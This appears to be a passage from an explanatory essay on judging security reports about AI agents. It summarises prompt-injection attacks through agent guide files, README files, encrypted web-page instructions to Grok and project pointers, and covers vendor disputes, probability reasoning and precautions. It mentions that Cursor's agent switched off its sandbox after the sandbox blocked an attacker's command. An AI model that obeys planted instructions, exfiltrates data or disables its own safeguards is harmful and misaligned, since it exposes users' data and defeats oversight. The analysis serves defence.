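Another team tested reachability more directly. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* describes Israeli researchers who searched the websites of large companies for guides written for AI agents. Of 8,265 such files, 120 contained potentially dangerous instructions, including commands to install software packages that didn't exist. The researchers registered a few of the missing names and uploaded harmless code that sent a signal back. Within an hour they received a signal from inside a Fortune 500 company,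 and several dozen more followed from other systems. The signals showed that agents in real companies ran a stranger's code, which a test on a researcher's own laptop can't show. Someone else registered another of the missing names and used it for malware, though it isn't known whether that infected anyone.

A reader can also check whether a published success rate is an average or a maximum. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that hidden instructions in a project's setup guide worked "in up to 85% of cases". "Up to" normally refers to the most successful condition in a study, so the average may be far lower.

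### When the maker says it isn't a flaw

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had chosen to trust the project. OpenAI had not answered a report from 27 July. Cursor never replied to Forever either, but it fixed its flaw three weeks after hearing of it.

Anthropic and Microsoft objected to how the attack was classified, which doesn't refute the attack itself. They have a case, since anyone who runs a stranger's program already gives it a good deal of access. But Claude Desktop and VS Code both had a check meant to keep a page inside its project folder, and Forever got past it because the check did not cover background scripts started by the page. There would have been little reason to build that check if trusting a project meant giving it access to the whole disk.

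Makers also disagree about trust. The security firm Wiz found that a project could contain a disguised pointer to a file elsewhere on the computer, so that an agent asked permission to edit one file and changed another. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated this critical or high severity and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. However, it added a warning around the time Wiz published, and newer versions of Claude Code work out where the pointer leads. A reader who saw only one maker's response could get a very different idea of the finding depending on which one it was.

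Anthropic's handling of the browser flaw is harder to interpret. It declined Forever's 23 July report but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. If both reports described the same flaw, Anthropic judged it inconsistently, and the acceptance is good independent support for Forever's claim. If Noma found a different flaw, or showed an attack that didn't need a trusted folder, the two decisions don't conflict. Help Net Security doesn't say whether the reports matched, so the acceptance shouldn't count as confirmation of Forever's. Comparing the two firms' technical descriptions would settle the question.

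News that a flaw is "still open" also goes out of date quickly. Codex and VS Code had no fix on 29 October but may have had one by December, so a reader should check each product's release notes before repeating the claim. Journalists sometimes do this checking. In July, reporters for The Hacker News unpacked the then-current version of Claude for Chrome and confirmed that the weaknesses found by Manifold Security were still there (*Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads*, 2026).

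Forever gains from the claim because it sells software to companies that worry about their coding agents, while the agents' makers would rather not have a flaw on record. As with the earlier demonstrations, the seller's commercial interest is more reason to doubt claims nobody has measured, such as Weizman's statement that the trust prompt gives "zero protection", than to doubt that a page could read the disk.

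### The same steps applied to Grok

A reader who weighs Adversa AI's claim about Grok, xAI's assistant, will get a different result. The first-hand report, Rony Utevsky's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), published on 20 August, is easy to find. It describes a web page that contains encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Filters that only read text can't read the instructions. Grok decrypts them by running code, treats the result as trustworthy, and sends the user's data to the attacker.

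Adversa calls the Grok attack "zero-click", although the user has to ask Grok to summarise the attacker's page. Adversa also refers to leaked "chat histories", but the researchers tested only the current conversation and didn't find out whether the attack could reach other chats, according to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026).

Unlike the report on built-in browsers, this claim includes a success rate, which Cyber Security News reports as roughly 40 per cent of about 20 attempts since June. For 8 successes in 20, the 95 per cent interval is about 19 to 64 per cent, so the attack is repeatable but the rate is imprecise. The rate also applies only to the web version of one model, Grok 4.5 Fast, and rates like this can change within weeks. Adversa's success rate with a related attack on Google's Gemini fell sharply over the summer,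 and the firm can't say why.

Adversa says that the attack on Grok still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after it reported the attack to xAI. Xakep writes that xAI confirmed the report, but Adversa says only that xAI "acknowledged" it, which may mean only that xAI received it. SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, declined to comment, according to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты*. Adversa withheld the attack text, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Adversa's post ends by recommending its own platform, which it says stopped the same attack on a coding agent.

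None of this is evidence that a criminal used the attack. But OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, describes Grok's use as "directly linked to harm" and lists passwords among the stolen data. The mention of passwords may come from a different attack, since Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) opens with an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that stole a password.

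### How far should a belief move?

A demonstration should change a reader's mind only as far as it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Probability theory expresses this as a rule about odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Even a dramatic demonstration adds little to a reader's confidence if she is already nearly sure of the claim. To take illustrative numbers, a reader might be 95 per cent sure that assistants of a certain kind can be hijacked, which is odds of 19 to 1. She then watches a demonstration that she considers three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The factor isn't larger because a demonstration can also appear when the claim is false, for example if the researchers weakened the product's settings or misread the result. Her new odds are 57 to 1,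 or about 98 per cent.

Her starting belief matters a great deal. Someone who began at 50 per cent would go to 75 after the same video. A high starting belief needs grounds, and for Grok there were some. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an earlier data leak that three volunteers reproduced on the first try. xAI closed the report, saying it had no practical impact.

The same demonstration can move a narrower belief much further. Before October, our reader might have thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a web page could make Cursor run an attacker's command. If a demonstration followed by a fix is 30 times as likely when this is true as when it is false, her estimate rises to about 95 per cent.

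Whether criminals use the attack is a separate question. Researchers look for flaws in popular products whether or not criminals are attacking them. If the demonstration is equally likely in both cases, the factor is 1, and a reader who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that criminals were using the attack should still think so, however impressive the demonstration was.

The factor can be greater than 1 when a report starts from a real attack. Forever's research on the Downloads folder began when its software detected a planted file, and such a discovery is much more likely if attackers are using the method. With a factor of 20, a 10 per cent belief that criminals are using it would rise to about 69 per cent. Publication can also give criminals an idea, but the possibility of future attacks isn't evidence that they are using the method now.

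Readers should apply the factor once for each independent piece of evidence, even if several articles report it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) cites Ars Technica for its statement that Grok was still leaking data, so counting both articles would count the same observation twice.

### The attacks that failed

Researchers rarely publish failed attacks on AI assistants. Conferences have little interest in them, and a failure may only mean that the attacker wasn't very good. This publication bias makes products look weaker than they are.

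If 50 teams each try an attack 20 times, and it works 1 per cent of the time, there will be about 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, and about nine teams will succeed at least once. If only those nine publish, the public sees nine successful demonstrations and no failures, and will probably conclude that the attack is reliable.

The bias barely weakens the claim that an attack is possible, because nine attacks did succeed. It does distort impressions of how often attacks work. It also distorts impressions of which product is safest, because popular targets such as Copilot attract more attempts.

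Reports that include failures deserve extra credit. At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity's researchers said they couldn't get Gemini in Chrome to tamper with a user's local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. Adversa also reported its failed attempts on Grok. News coverage can include this information too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Some Agentic AI Browsers Come with Major Cybersecurity Risks* states how many browsers the University of Washington researchers tested, which is far more useful than reporting only that they completed an attack on one.

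### Acting before anyone has counted the harm

It can be reasonable to act on proof that an attack is possible, because waiting for a count of victims is also risky. In Cline's case, anyone who waited for proof that the attack had been used would have learned of it from the tampered release itself. Thefts that leave no visible trace, like the one Forever demonstrated, may never be counted.

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how its cost compares with the loss it might prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's 200 developers each spend half an hour moving login keys out of reach of their coding agents, at a total cost of about €6,000. If a theft of those keys would cost €600,000, the precaution pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a theft by more than one percentage point. The company doesn't need a count of victims to believe that it will. Banning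 coding assistants might cost €900,000 a year in lost work, which is more than the company would lose even if one such theft a year were certain. On these figures, showing that the theft is possible is enough to justify moving the keys, but not banning the assistants.

A developer can open unfamiliar projects in a virtual machine that contains no keys. TechRadar reports that Forever also advises against starting an agent in the Downloads folder and recommends leaving approval prompts and sandboxes on. These habits take little effort but don't provide complete protection. In Forever's test of Cursor, the sandbox blocked the attacker's command, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again. For teams using Codex or VS Code, Weizman suggests reviewing the list of trusted projects on each machine and checking the web pages in them.

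Someone who uses an assistant in a browser can make it ask before it acts. Manifold scored the flaw in Claude for Chrome at 7.7 when the assistant asks for approval, which is the default, and at 9.6 when the user has switched approval off. A person who only wants summaries of news articles can also run the assistant in a browser profile that isn't logged in to mail or a bank. After Zenity's talk, SC Media advised that using any AI browser is probably unwise. That advice is much harder to follow for someone who depends on one, for instance because a disability makes ordinary browsing slow, than for someone who gets little out of it.

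An insurer can't set a fair premium without some idea of how often customers lose money, so it has less freedom to act just because an attack is possible. Lawmakers considering a ban face a similar difficulty, because a ban would burden everybody. They could start with a less burdensome rule, such as requiring the makers of assistants to keep logs and report confirmed attacks, which would also begin to provide the missing attack counts.
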